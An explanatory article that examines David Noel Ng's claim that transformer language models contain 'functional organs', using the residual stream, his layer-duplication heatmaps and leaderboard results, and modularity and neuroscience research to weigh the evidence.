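# Do transformer layers form functional organs? Heatmap boundaries, copied weights and layer removal

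## Layers, the residual stream and the question about organs

Large language models are neural networks that predict how a text continues. Nearly all of them are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen, to produce a prediction. Each layer has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers are still working out what the individual layers do and whether neighbouring layers group into larger working units.

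In March 2026 David Noel Ng, a hobbyist who writes online as dnhkng, proposed that models develop "organs", runs of neighbouring layers that each do one complete job and help only as a whole. He had taken a finished model of 72 billion weights, run a block of seven middle layers twice without changing any weight, and reached first place on a public leaderboard. The model still worked with the repeated layers, probably because of the residual stream, a design feature that all ordinary transformers share. The residual stream is also the basis for some of the rival explanations for his result.

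### What a layer does

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) called an embedding for each one. Every layer then computes something from the tokens' vectors and adds the result to them. Within a layer, attention copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the current token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

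Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing of its own. They analyzed models with at most two layers and no feed-forward networks, but large models have the same additive design.

The value of the residual stream at a given layer is the hidden state. Write x_l for the hidden state that layer l receives, and F_l for everything that layer l computes from it. Then

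```
x_(l+1) = x_l + F_l(x_l)
```

Numbering starts at 0, so x_0 is the embedding and layer 0 turns it into x_1. The equation leaves out two details that matter little here. Attention and the feed-forward network add their outputs one after the other, and x_l has to stand for the vectors of all tokens together, because attention draws on other tokens.

Applying the equation over and over gives the output of a model with L layers:

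```
x_L = x_0 + F_0(x_0) + F_1(x_1) + ... + F_(L-1)(x_(L-1))
```

The final hidden state is the embedding plus one contribution per layer. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Hidden states and updates are easy to confuse. The hidden state x_l is the accumulated total, while the update F_l(x_l) is what layer l adds to it. Two neighbouring hidden states can be nearly identical even when the updates on either side of them are unrelated.

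### Leaving layers out and running them twice

Without the addition, the equation would be x_(l+1) = F_l(x_l). Every layer would then have to re-encode all the information that later layers need, as Nicolini (2026) points out in *The hidden graphs behind residual connections*. Removing a layer from such a network gives the next one input in a form that it never handled in training. According to *When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization* (2023), the representation in these plain networks collapses when a single layer is removed.

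If layer l is removed from a transformer, layer l+1 receives x_l instead of x_l + F_l(x_l), so it still gets most of its input. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* why the model may fail anyway. Dropping a few terms from the sum might hardly matter if the terms were numerous and independent, but each layer computes its term from the total of everything before it. A deletion therefore changes the input of every later layer, and they would generally expect such a mismatch to be very damaging. The damage stays small if the hidden state changes slowly from layer to layer.

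As a made-up example, suppose the residual stream vector has length 100 and a layer adds an update of length 5 at right angles to it. Deleting that layer changes the direction of the next layer's input by about three degrees. If the update had length 100, the change would be 45 degrees, and there would be little reason to expect the rest of the model to work properly.

Repeating layers relies on the same property. All layers add to the same vector in the same coordinates, so a later layer's output is at least in the right form to feed into an earlier one. Most modern models also rescale the input to each part of a layer, so later layers don't receive oversized inputs when repetition makes the vector longer.

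Ablation means removing the contribution of a layer or block and measuring what the model loses. Duplication means running a block a second time, with the same weights, in a single forward pass (one trip of the input through the model). The notation [i, j) stands for the contiguous block of layers from i to j minus 1; Ng writes (i, j) for the same thing. In a model with nine layers, the block [2, 7) consists of layers 2 to 6, and the three versions of the forward pass look like this:

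```
normal:               0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8

[2, 7) ablated:       0 → 1 → 7 → 8

[2, 7) duplicated:    0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6
                            → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8
```

The duplicated model makes fourteen layer passes with the weights of nine layers. The step from layer 6 back to layer 2 is the loop junction. During training, layer 2 received only the output of layer 1, but now it also receives the output of layer 6. Ng singled this out as the weird part. Ablation also creates an unfamiliar connection, from layer 1 to layer 7. With either method, a bad score may come from the missing or extra computation, or from a poor fit between the newly connected layers.

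The two operations are closer relatives than they look. Let S be the sum of everything that layers 2 to 6 add in a normal run, so that x_7 = x_2 + S. Layer 7 then receives one of the following:

```
ablated:       x_2
normal:        x_2 + S
duplicated:    x_2 + S + S'
```

Here S' is what the same five layers add on their second pass. Nicolini calculates that S' is roughly equal to S when the updates are small compared with the stream. Under that approximation, ablation removes the block's contribution to the stream and duplication roughly doubles it.

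Nicolini presents this as a hypothesis about the mechanism, not yet a proof. It could easily fail. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear old information from the stream by adding its negative. Such a component adds −v where v is present, so on a second pass it may have nothing left to clear. The approximation also requires the layers to respond smoothly to a shifted input, which is most doubtful at the loop junction.

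### The exchange on Hacker News

On 10 March 2026 Ng shared his blog post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*. His opening text already claimed that layers had to be duplicated in whole blocks. He reported that duplicating one layer did nothing, duplicating too many made the model worse, and only blocks of about seven layers worked.

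A commenter called patchnull offered a simpler explanation based on centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two layers' representations are. CKA is high when two layers arrange the same inputs in the same pattern, regardless of rotation or overall scale. In patchnull's experience, the middle layers of most large models have representations surprisingly similar to their neighbours'. On this account, duplicating those layers would give the model more computation where it already does useful refinement, without disturbing the layers that encode the input and output. Patchnull also wondered whether choosing which layers to duplicate by similarity might work better than taking a contiguous block.

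Hidden states can be very similar even when every layer's update is unrelated to all the others. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) analyse an idealised stack of such layers in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. Its hidden states are alike because each one makes up nearly all of the next, and the CKA between the states after 40 and 41 layers is 40/41, or about 0.98. In fifteen of the sixteen real models they measured, the hidden states were on the whole more alike than in the idealised stack, mostly because real updates are correlated. They warn against concluding that the layers do little. Patchnull's observation is therefore probably right, and it helps explain why duplication works, but it doesn't show what any given layer is for.

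Ng replied by pointing patchnull to the boundaries in his heatmaps. He wrote that they were open to interpretation but suggested to him that models develop "'organs' for processing different types of data", and that duplicating less than the whole organ brings no benefit. He added that this was "quite different to what you usually see, which is via layer ablation experiments". He may have meant only that ablation is the more common method, or also that it usually gives different results.

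Another of his replies in the same thread makes it clearer what he meant by types of data. He had noticed that models could hold a conversation in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of letters and digits. This suggested to him that the model translates Base64 into a form its regular machinery can use. He asked why, if there is a translation organ, there wouldn't also be organs for mathematics or emotion, which he had set out to find.

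Ng and patchnull were talking about different kinds of heatmap. Patchnull's evidence belongs in a similarity heatmap, a grid in which, as in Google Research's *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, the cell (i, j) holds the CKA score between layer i and layer j. Ng's heatmaps are duplication maps. Each cell represents a block of layers, defined by its start and end layers, and its colour shows how the test score changes when that block is run twice. Nicolini draws the same distinction when he calls Ng's grids intervention maps, in which each pixel corresponds to an actual change made to the model. Yet earlier in the same essay he writes that the summed update between two layers is similar to what Ng's heatmaps measure, which is wrong because Ng measured test scores. Another commenter, ibestvina, asked whether correlating the outputs of all layers would give similar results to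 the sweep of duplications. Answering that requires an experiment, because the definitions of the two grids don't imply that they will agree.

A third participant, doctorpangloss, suggested to Ng that the patterns might be artifacts of how Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model Ng had used, trained its models. Perhaps the team had initialised later layers with weights copied from earlier ones, but doctorpangloss offered no evidence for this guess. Ng replied that models from all the big labs show similar patterns. He thinks the stack of layers starts out undifferentiated, like stem cells, and that pre-training (the long first phase of training, on vast amounts of text) pushes it to develop structure.

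By 4 April, patchnull's comment was shown in the thread as flagged and without its text. Ng's remark about boundaries therefore appears below an empty entry, and readers may find the exchange hard to follow.

Elsewhere in the thread, several people credited the residual stream. WithinReason thought that it keeps the representation consistent across layers. Evangambit, discussing models that hobbyists had assembled from the layers of other models, argued that it is the only reason the first dimension of a late layer should mean anything similar to the first dimension of an early one. Gwern recalled that researchers had pointed out since 2015 that one can remove or add layers in residual networks, because each layer does a small part of the work. These points don't directly contradict Ng, but they make a model's survival after duplication weak evidence for organs, since a residual network without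 any organs might survive as well. The improvement in scores and the sharp edges in the maps still need explaining.

### What the exchange left open

Ng interprets the boundaries in his maps as the edges of organs. A score could also drop at a certain start or end layer because the loop junction there joins two poorly matched hidden states, or because the block has begun to include layers that convert tokens into internal form, which Ng thinks should happen only once. Only some of these explanations involve a unit that specialises in a type of data.

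Copied weights are a plausible explanation for the patterns, because some developers deepen a model during training by copying layers they have already trained. Ng's answer, if correct, is evidence that the patterns are not just a quirk of Qwen. It is weaker evidence against copying in general, because several labs might use the same method, and it does not distinguish organs from other causes that transformers have in common. The phrase "all the big labs" is also broad. The current models that Ng named in the thread were GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5, all of which anyone can download, and an outsider cannot rearrange the layers of a model whose weights are secret.

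If a block works only as a whole, removing one of its layers should disrupt its function. By contrast, the argument of Gromov and colleagues implies that a layer should be fairly easy to remove from any stretch of the stack where the hidden state changes slowly. The middle layers that patchnull described look like such a stretch, and the seven layers Ng duplicated also came from the middle of the stack.

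## What would count as a functional organ

Ng (2026) doesn't define an organ in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, the blog post behind the Hacker News thread, and mostly uses the word "circuit" instead. He explains the idea most clearly when he compares seven neighbouring layers to the steps of a recipe. He argues that repeating one step does little, but repeating the whole recipe gives the model a second pass at the problem. In GLM-4.7, one of the newer models he scanned, he describes a "math organ" with boundaries on both sides. He says that pre-training formed such structures, and that the model's map for questions about emotions has no matching patch.

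These remarks contain several claims, and some could be false while the others hold. A functional organ in Ng's sense has to meet four conditions:

- Contiguity: it is an unbroken run of layers [i, j).
- Completeness: the whole block does one job, and no part of the block does that job alone.
- Selectivity: the job serves some data types or tasks and not others.
- Formation in training: the model developed the block by learning, and nobody built it in.

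D(B, T) is the change in the score on task T when block B runs twice. If B is complete, D(B, T) should be clearly positive, while duplicating any shorter block inside B should bring roughly no gain. Under gradual refinement, where each of seven layers makes a small improvement by itself, duplicating three or four of them should bring about half the gain, and duplicating one might bring a gain too small to measure. The absence of a gain from single layers therefore isn't enough to establish completeness, and the results for intermediate lengths matter more. Ng's results partly address this problem. When he repeated a single middle layer several times, the scores usually got a lot worse, which we wouldn't expect if each layer made a small improvement. But that procedure also pushes the hidden state further and further from anything the layer received in training.

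Selectivity requires D(B, T) to be large and D(B, U) to be small for other tasks U. The cutoff for "small" is partly a convention. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) disabled parts of a model and decided before measuring the effects that the largest side effect could be at most a third of the intended effect.

A map of a finished model cannot show that a functional organ formed during training. That requires saved copies of the model from different points in training. This matters here because doctorpangloss suspected that layers had been copied, which could create block structure directly.

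By these conditions, the block behind Ng's leaderboard result isn't a good example of an organ. Ng tested blocks on hard arithmetic and judging emotions. He chose these tasks to be as different as possible because he reasoned that a block that improves both must be structural, not specific to one task. He then picked the block with the best combined score, and it improved scores on five of the leaderboard's six benchmarks. The block may be complete, but it doesn't seem selective. The arithmetic patch in GLM-4.7 is a better candidate.

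### Stages, circuits and scattered modules

Researchers have several other terms for the working parts of a model, and evidence for these parts often isn't evidence for organs.

| Unit | What it consists of | Unbroken run of whole layers? | Selective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ | a block of layers | yes | yes |
| Stage | a range of layers | yes | no, it works on every input |
| Circuit | a subgraph of attention heads and neurons | no | usually |
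| Scattered module | a group of neurons in many layers | no | yes |

Reading in tokens is the standard example of a stage. Ng has also called the layers that do this an organ, but every input needs them, so they fail the selectivity condition.

In interpretability research, the study of how models compute their outputs, a circuit is a set of attention heads (the parallel units of a layer's attention) and neurons (the individual units of its feed-forward network), and the connections between them. A circuit for addition might use a few units in each of fifteen layers and leave the rest of those layers free for other work. Ng's circuits consist of whole layers, so finding a circuit in the usual sense doesn't confirm that the layers form an organ.

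Modules can be scattered in the same way. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the neurons of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, into groups by function, and each group has members in different layers. The researchers choose the number of groups. When they raise it from ten to twenty, a general writing group splits into creative, formal and professional writing. Similarly, the number of different organs Ng's method can reveal depends on how many tasks he tests.

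### Input forms and tasks

Ng's phrase "different types of data" could mean different forms of input, such as Chinese, program code or Base64, or different tasks, such as arithmetic or judging emotions. Writing a question about the capital of France in Base64 instead of English changes its form but not the task. Ng's two test tasks are both given in English, so the maps in his post compare tasks and don't test input forms.

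If Ng is right that early layers translate every form of input into a shared representation and late layers translate it back, any parts specialised for Base64 or Chinese should be near the ends of the stack, and specialisation in the middle should depend only on the task.

The form of a question is hard to separate from its task. Arithmetic questions are full of digits and descriptions of social situations are not, so a block that seems to serve arithmetic might just process digits. A clean test would change one and hold the other fixed. For example, it could include the same sum in digits, in English words and in Chinese, plus a question with many digits but no arithmetic, such as which of several phone numbers appeared earlier in a text.

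### Ng's argument as premises

Ng doesn't set out his argument in steps, but it amounts to this:

1. Duplication maps have sharp edges: moving the start or end of the repeated block by a layer or so changes the score abruptly.
2. The edges are not noise.
3. Only whole blocks help.
4. The edges differ between tasks.
5. No simpler cause draws such edges.

Therefore, models contain functional organs.

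Real edges in the heatmaps (premises 1 and 2) would need an explanation, but they wouldn't establish that the layers form organs. Even showing that the edges are real isn't trivial, since Ng's arithmetic test had only 16 questions and one or two answers could change the colour of a cell. His evidence for completeness is that partial blocks fail (premise 3), and his evidence for selectivity is the difference between tasks (premise 4). The maps can't test contiguity, because they contain only unbroken blocks and so couldn't reveal a unit consisting of layers 20, 24 and 31. To argue that organs form in training, Ng relies mostly on his observation that models from different labs show similar patterns.

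The argument depends mostly on premise 5, that no simpler cause would explain the results, and Ng considers few alternatives. He rejects gradual refinement because single-layer repeats failed. Another possible cause is a poor fit at the loop junction, and Ng himself suspects that some fine-tuning (further training) of the two layers on either side of it would improve his models. This explanation would be less convincing if the edges really differed between tasks, because the same two layers meet at the junction whatever the question is about. But a difference between two maps is weaker evidence than it looks.

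### Why one selective effect is not enough

If duplicating a block improves arithmetic scores but leaves emotion scores unchanged, the arithmetic test may simply be more sensitive. Duplication could make all of the model's processing slightly better, which would raise scores on a test where the model had narrowly missed many answers, but not on one where it already scored close to its limit. Damaging a block raises the same problem, because performance usually drops first on the harder task.

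Neuropsychologists, who infer what brain regions do from the effects of injuries, look for a double dissociation: one injury affects task A and not B, and another affects B and not A. In Ng's setting it would look like this, with made-up changes in score:

```
                         arithmetic    emotions
duplicate block P            +8            0
duplicate block Q             0           +8
```

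Differences in sensitivity can't easily explain this pattern, because arithmetic would have to be the more sensitive test for block P and the less sensitive one for block Q. The first row alone is a single dissociation. To show a double dissociation in GLM-4.7, we would need both the arithmetic patch and a block that improves emotion scores without changing arithmetic scores.

Finding similar representations is no substitute for such interventions. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) notes that studies correlating language models with brain activity can show a resemblance, but not whether processing stages are separable. Similarity heatmaps have the same limitation.

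### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a double dissociation can mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip from early home computers. They simulated the chip running three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour. Then they disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether the chip still reached the first frame of each game.

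| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| no game affected | 1,565 |
| one game fails | 186 |
| two games fail | 200 |
| all three games fail | 1,560 |

Of the chip's transistors, 186 appear to be specific to a single game, though the published counts add up to one more than the total. Disabling one that only Donkey Kong needs and another that only Space Invaders needs would give a perfect double dissociation. Yet Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because transistors implement simple functions such as adding bits, and none of them specialises in a game. Presumably the games relied on different operations while starting up. The chip does have real modules, including registers and an arithmetic unit, but they divide the work by operation, not by game.

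An arithmetic patch in a duplication map could arise in the same way. The block might do something general, such as reproducing a long string exactly, that is necessary for computing cube roots of twelve-digit numbers but not for rating anger.

The comparison is not entirely fair to Ng, because seven layers of his 72-billion-weight model contain about six billion weights, a much larger share than one transistor. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling something as large as the console's graphics chip might roughly separate functions, although they wouldn't call that understanding. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) imagines a neuropsychologist who tests a hundred computers damaged with a hammer, selects those with only a video problem, and finds that the damage overlaps at the video card. She is right that the display needs the card, but she still doesn't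 know how the computer works.

Jonas and Kording also doubted that the transistors' apparent roles would carry over to other games. By the same standard, a real maths organ should affect performance on algebra, word problems and other calculations that weren't used to find it, but not on a range of unrelated tasks. Ng's maps use one test per task type, so they can't show whether a region meets this standard.

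### Tests of modularity in neural networks

Researchers have long looked for specialised parts in neural networks, mostly parts much smaller than a block of layers. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze the weights of a trained network and learned a mask that kept or removed each weight. The mask had to preserve performance on one task while keeping as few weights as possible. They treated the remaining weights as the module for that task. They then inverted the mask, removing the module and keeping everything else, to test whether the network lost that task but could still do others.

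In one experiment, networks had to add two separate pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d. For a recurrent network, a type that processes its input step by step, the accuracies were:

| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| only those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| all except those | 2% | 100% |

This is a very clean double dissociation (1% is chance level), but both modules do addition, so the network had learned the same operation twice. Csordás and colleagues found that whether weights were shared depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that a network has separate modules, but much weaker evidence that those modules do different kinds of work.

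Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, found that neurons in transformers mostly specialise in one function and that these specialised neurons cluster into groups by function. Disturbing a group significantly affected its function. They also tracked the groups during pre-training, as the formation condition requires, and found that the modular structure stabilised before the individual neurons did.

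More recent work uses categories from brain science. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compares the mechanisms for getting the form of language right with those for using it, for instance in reasoning. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, describe that paper's result as some degree of separation and then divide reasoning further. They used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of feed-forward neurons mattered most, disrupted those neurons, and measured the accuracy on every other task.

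| Neurons disrupted | Accuracy drop, other tasks in the same domain | Accuracy drop, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (maths, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The effects go in both directions and carry over to tasks that weren't used to select the neurons, so this is much stronger evidence of selectivity than a difference between two of Ng's maps. Training also seems to matter. In GPT-2, an old model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning weren't separate from one another.

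However, the important neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same mid-to-late layers, so the modules aren't blocks of layers. Few neurons were shared between domains, and only the language neurons were also substantially present in early layers. Running a block of those mid-to-late layers twice would repeat the neurons for both arithmetic and social reasoning. Han and colleagues averaged the locations over six models of different depths, which could blur a narrow arithmetic block in any single model. Even with that caveat, their results support the existence of specialised parts but not of functional organs.

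Salomone and colleagues found weaker evidence of specialisation in Command A+, a mixture-of-experts model, which splits the feed-forward network in a layer into many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. The team identified six families of 16 experts each, for maths, code, general knowledge, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, based on how often the model used them on each kind of text. They then disabled each family and compared the damage with that from disabling 16 random experts. Only the Arabic family was selective by a strict statistical test on an independent set of texts. Spanish looked selective on one set of texts, but on another, disabling its experts also harmed Arabic. Maths looked selective when the team measured the probability the model gave to correct solutions. It looked entangled with general reasoning when they counted correct answers, but that count used only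 25 maths problems.

This doesn't directly contradict Han and colleagues, who selected single neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Whole experts are much coarser units, and how often an expert is used is a poor guide to what it does. The only family to survive was also specific to a form of input rather than to a task like the arithmetic in Ng's maps.

A duplication map contains something like the random comparison, because it shows the effect of duplicating every other block of the same length. But Ng scored each of his tasks in only one way, and in Command A+ changing the scoring method changed whether maths looked selective.

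## Ng's duplication maps and the boundaries read from them

Ng got the idea for his scan from Goliath-120b, a model that another hobbyist, the Hugging Face user Alpindale, released in November 2023. It alternates blocks of layers from Xwin and Euryale, two fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 70B. According to Ng, Goliath runs layers 0 to 15 of Xwin, then layers 8 to 23 of Euryale, then layers 17 to 31 of Xwin, and continues this way up to layer 79. Each switch jumps back seven or eight layers, so most layer positions occur twice, once from each model. Goliath has 137 layers, while the two source models have 80 each.

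Ng thought Goliath's performance was decent but no breakthrough. He was surprised that it worked at all, since some of its layers receive the output of layers that normally come after them. He took this as a sign that the middle layers share a representation that tolerates rearrangement. Goliath's two parent models descend from the same model, so Goliath is close to a single model that repeats its own layers, and Ng decided to try repeating layers within one model.

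### The scan and its two tests

The scan duplicates every possible block, one at a time. A model with N layers has N(N + 1)/2 blocks, so Qwen2-72B, with 80 layers, has 3,240, or 3,241 variants including the original. In the map, the row gives the start of the block and the column gives its end. Cells on the diagonal represent repeating a single layer, and the cell in the top right corner represents running the whole model twice.

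Running the six leaderboard benchmarks on one variant would have taken days, so Ng needed short tests that a program could score. He first tried creative writing with a second model as the judge, but generating hundreds of words per variant would have taken weeks. He settled on 16 arithmetic questions and 16 scenarios from EQ-Bench, a benchmark in which the model reads about a social situation and predicts, from 0 to 100, how strongly a character feels certain emotions. Testing each variant then took a few minutes on his two gaming graphics cards.

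The arithmetic questions are very hard, and the model has to answer without any written working. Ng noticed that models often get such numbers almost right but leave off the last digit, so he gives partial credit. His function pads the shorter number with zeros and then computes

```
score = (1 − |a − e| / max(a, e)) × (1 − p/n)
```

where a is the correct answer, e is the model's answer, p is the number of zeros added and n is the length of the longer number. One of his examples asks for the cube root of 74,088,893,247, which is 4,200 to the nearest whole number. Some possible answers would score as follows:

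| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 4,200 | 1.00 |
| 4,300 | 0.98 |
| 420 | 0.75 |
| 9,999 | 0.42 |

A rough guess with the right number of digits earns nearly full marks, so the test mostly measures whether the model gets the size of the number right. Partial credit makes sense for a scan, because all-or-nothing marking would hide small differences between variants. But with partial credit, a block that only made the model less likely to drop a digit would look like an arithmetic block.

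### The winning block on the leaderboard

The best cell for the two tests combined was (45, 52), which repeats layers 45 to 51 and increases the model from 72 to 78 billion weights. Ng found this cell using Qwen2-72B, but he applied the duplication to calme-2.1-qwen2-72b, another developer's fine-tuned version of that model. He submitted the result to the leaderboard as RYS-XLarge, where RYS stands for "Repeat Your Self".

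The percentages Ng reported, the largest of which is +17.72%, are relative changes, not percentage points. MaziyarPanahi's *calme-2.1-qwen2-72b* lists the model's scores before duplication, and leaderboard-pr-bot's *Adding Evaluation Results* lists the scores afterwards. The relative changes calculated from these scores match all of Ng's percentages.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Change in points | Relative change |
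|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 | −2.05% |
| BBH | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 | +2.51% |
| MATH, level 5 | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 | +8.16% |
| GPQA | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 | +2.58% |
| MuSR | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 | +17.72% |
| MMLU-Pro | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 | +0.31% |
| Average | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 | +2.61% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from MATH and MuSR. The other four benchmarks together gained 0.37 points. *Challenging Human-Level Models* describes MuSR as long word problems in which the model solves murder mysteries, assigns people to tasks or works out where objects are. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as avoiding capital letters, was the only benchmark that got worse, although dnhkng claimed on Hacker News that all the benchmarks improved.

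The relative gain on MuSR looks large partly because of the leaderboard's scale. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* explains that the leaderboard subtracts the score of random guessing and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 100. A model only slightly better than guessing therefore has a low score, and a small improvement is a large percentage gain. On MuSR, the 3.57-point gain corresponds to roughly two or three percentage points of accuracy, depending on which of the three kinds of problem improved. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, accuracy rises by about a third of a percentage point.

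Scores on MATH and MuSR can also change by three or four points because of ordinary differences in training. A sibling of the starting model, trained by the same process for longer and with slightly different settings, scored about five points higher on MATH and 3.6 points lower on MuSR. Gains of this size are still remarkable when they come without any training.

Ng never looked at the leaderboard benchmarks while searching, so he fairly calls the result pure out-of-sample validation. A block he had picked with 32 questions went on to help a slightly different model on much broader tests, which would be unlikely if the block had won by luck alone. But the argument for organs depends on where the block starts and ends, and the leaderboard result is for a single block. It can't show that the gain would disappear if the block started at layer 44 or ended one layer earlier.

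### What the edges look like

The definition of an organ implies a particular shape in the map. Take a made-up model with ten layers in which repeating layers 0, 1, 8 or 9 always does harm. Suppose that layers 3 to 5 form an organ. A block then helps only if it contains all three of those layers and none of the harmful ones. If the middle layers instead refine the hidden state gradually, any block within layers 2 to 7 helps, and longer ones help more. The two maps would look like this (+ gain, − loss, · no change):

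```
            organ [3, 6)                gradual refinement
            end j                       end j
start i     3  4  5  6  7  8  9         3  4  5  6  7  8  9
   1        −  −  −  −  −  −  −         −  −  −  −  −  −  −
   2        ·  ·  ·  +  +  +  −         +  +  +  +  +  +  −
   3           ·  ·  +  +  +  −            +  +  +  +  +  −
   4              ·  ·  ·  ·  −               +  +  +  +  −
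   5                 ·  ·  ·  −                  +  +  +  −
   6                    ·  ·  −                     +  +  −
   7                       ·  −                        +  −
```

Both maps have sharp edges where the duplicated block starts to include harmful layers. Only an organ produces a second pair of edges, where the block becomes too short to contain it. An organ should therefore appear as a rectangle away from the diagonal, and gradual refinement as a triangle that touches the diagonal.

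Ng's arithmetic map for Qwen2-72B looks more like the triangle. Ng reports that repeating a block that starts at any layer and ends before about layer 60 seems to improve the score. Repeating only the very first layers or almost any of the last 20 lowers it, and those last layers appear as a vertical blue wall on the right of the map. He adds that where the block starts matters much less than the wall might suggest. The wall is a boundary, but a stage that turns the model's internal representation back into words would explain it at least as well as an organ would.

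The same map conflicts with Ng's remark on Hacker News that only blocks of about seven layers work. If a block can start at any layer and stop anywhere before layer 60, many blocks of 30 or 40 layers improve the arithmetic score. The remark may hold for the combined score, because according to Ng the EQ map looks very different from the arithmetic one. Adding the two scores can leave a small bright region that neither map shows.

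His best candidate for an organ is the arithmetic patch in GLM-4.7. It consists of blocks that start at layer 35 and have end values from 43 to 46, so they repeat eight to eleven layers. The ends fit the rectangle in the example quite well. If layers 35 to 42 form the organ, a block that stops earlier would miss part of it, and one that runs up to three layers longer would still contain it.

The starting boundary is harder to explain. A block starting at layer 33 or 34 would also contain all of layers 35 to 42, so repeating it should help too. If the gain disappears there, an incomplete organ can't be the reason. Repeating layers 33 and 34 might be harmful, or layer 35 might be an unusually good place for the loop to re-enter the stack. Ng could defend the organ with the first explanation, but he would need evidence that repeating those two layers does harm. A first test would be to repeat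 them separately and check the arithmetic score.

### The second model

In *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, Ng repeated the scan on Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and smaller model, to check whether his first result was a fluke of Qwen2-72B. Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers and therefore 2,080 possible blocks. The useful blocks were again in the middle of the stack. He describes the arithmetic map as a broad improvement that drops off at the edges, and the EQ map as having a tighter useful region with sharper boundaries.

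| Block | Extra layers | Change in arithmetic | Change in EQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (24, 35), best for arithmetic and overall | 11 | +0.1203 | +0.0900 |
| (29, 34), best for EQ | 5 | +0.0644 | +0.0975 |

These are scores between 0 and 1, averaged over the 16 questions of each test. The unmodified model scored 0.8763 on arithmetic and 0.7394 on EQ in a related sweep.

The five layers that work best for EQ lie inside the eleven that work best for arithmetic, and both blocks improve both tests, which is far from a double dissociation. The differences between the two blocks are also tiny. On 16 questions, one question is worth at most 0.0625. The shorter block leads on EQ by about an eighth of one question, and the longer block leads on arithmetic by about nine tenths of one.

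Ng also tried repeating several blocks at once, in case one improved arithmetic and another improved EQ. There were too many combinations to test, so he used a beam search, which kept the 24 best combinations at each step and extended only those. It evaluated 3,024 candidates in 14 hours. The best candidate that increased the model's size by at most 20% repeated (43, 45) and (28, 34), and it gained 0.0978 on arithmetic and 0.1232 on EQ. The best candidate of any size repeated four blocks, adding 31 layers, for a combined gain of 0.2397.

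That's only slightly more than the 0.2104 from (24, 35) alone, with nearly three times the overhead. Ng concludes that the blocks interact and that some combinations cancel out. If the stack contained several organs with separate jobs, we might have expected their benefits to add up better, at least across tests as different as arithmetic and emotions. But the arithmetic score was already close to its limit of 1, which left little room for further gains, so I wouldn't put much weight on this as evidence against separate organs.

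### Whether only whole blocks help

In his first post, Ng reported that repeating a single layer almost never helps. He tested this more thoroughly on Qwen3.5-27B by running each of its 64 layers between two and eight times in a row, which gave 448 variants. Running layer 10 three times improved arithmetic by 0.0774 and left EQ almost unchanged. The largest EQ gain came from running layer 27 twice, but it was only 0.0131 and arithmetic got worse. Apart from layer 10, these results mostly agree with the first post.

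Ng then built larger tests, with 120 arithmetic questions and 139 EQ scenarios. He took about a hundred of the best variants from each of his search methods, 397 in total, and scored them all again. Four of them offered the best trade-off between size and performance, meaning that no smaller variant did better:

| Block | Layers repeated | Change in arithmetic | Change in EQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (33, 34) | 1 | +0.0179 | +0.0945 |
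| (31, 34) | 3 | +0.0207 | +0.0972 |
| (30, 35) | 5 | +0.0279 | +0.0979 |
| (26, 34) | 8 | +0.0279 | +0.1009 |

Repeating layer 33 alone gives about 94% of the EQ gain of the best eight-layer block. At least for EQ, this contradicts the claim that only whole blocks help. Ng still says the table is exactly what his hypothesis predicts. He thinks a core unit around layers 30 to 34 performs a complete reasoning operation, and that a larger block only adds helpful context. He jokes that (33, 34) is both a block and a single layer, and that calling it a block makes the story nicer.

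All four blocks in the table contain layer 33, and so do (24, 35), (29, 34) and both of the best combinations from the beam search. One could therefore still claim that there is an organ by shrinking it to that layer, but it would then be an ordinary layer, and the claim that it works only as a whole would no longer be about groups of layers.

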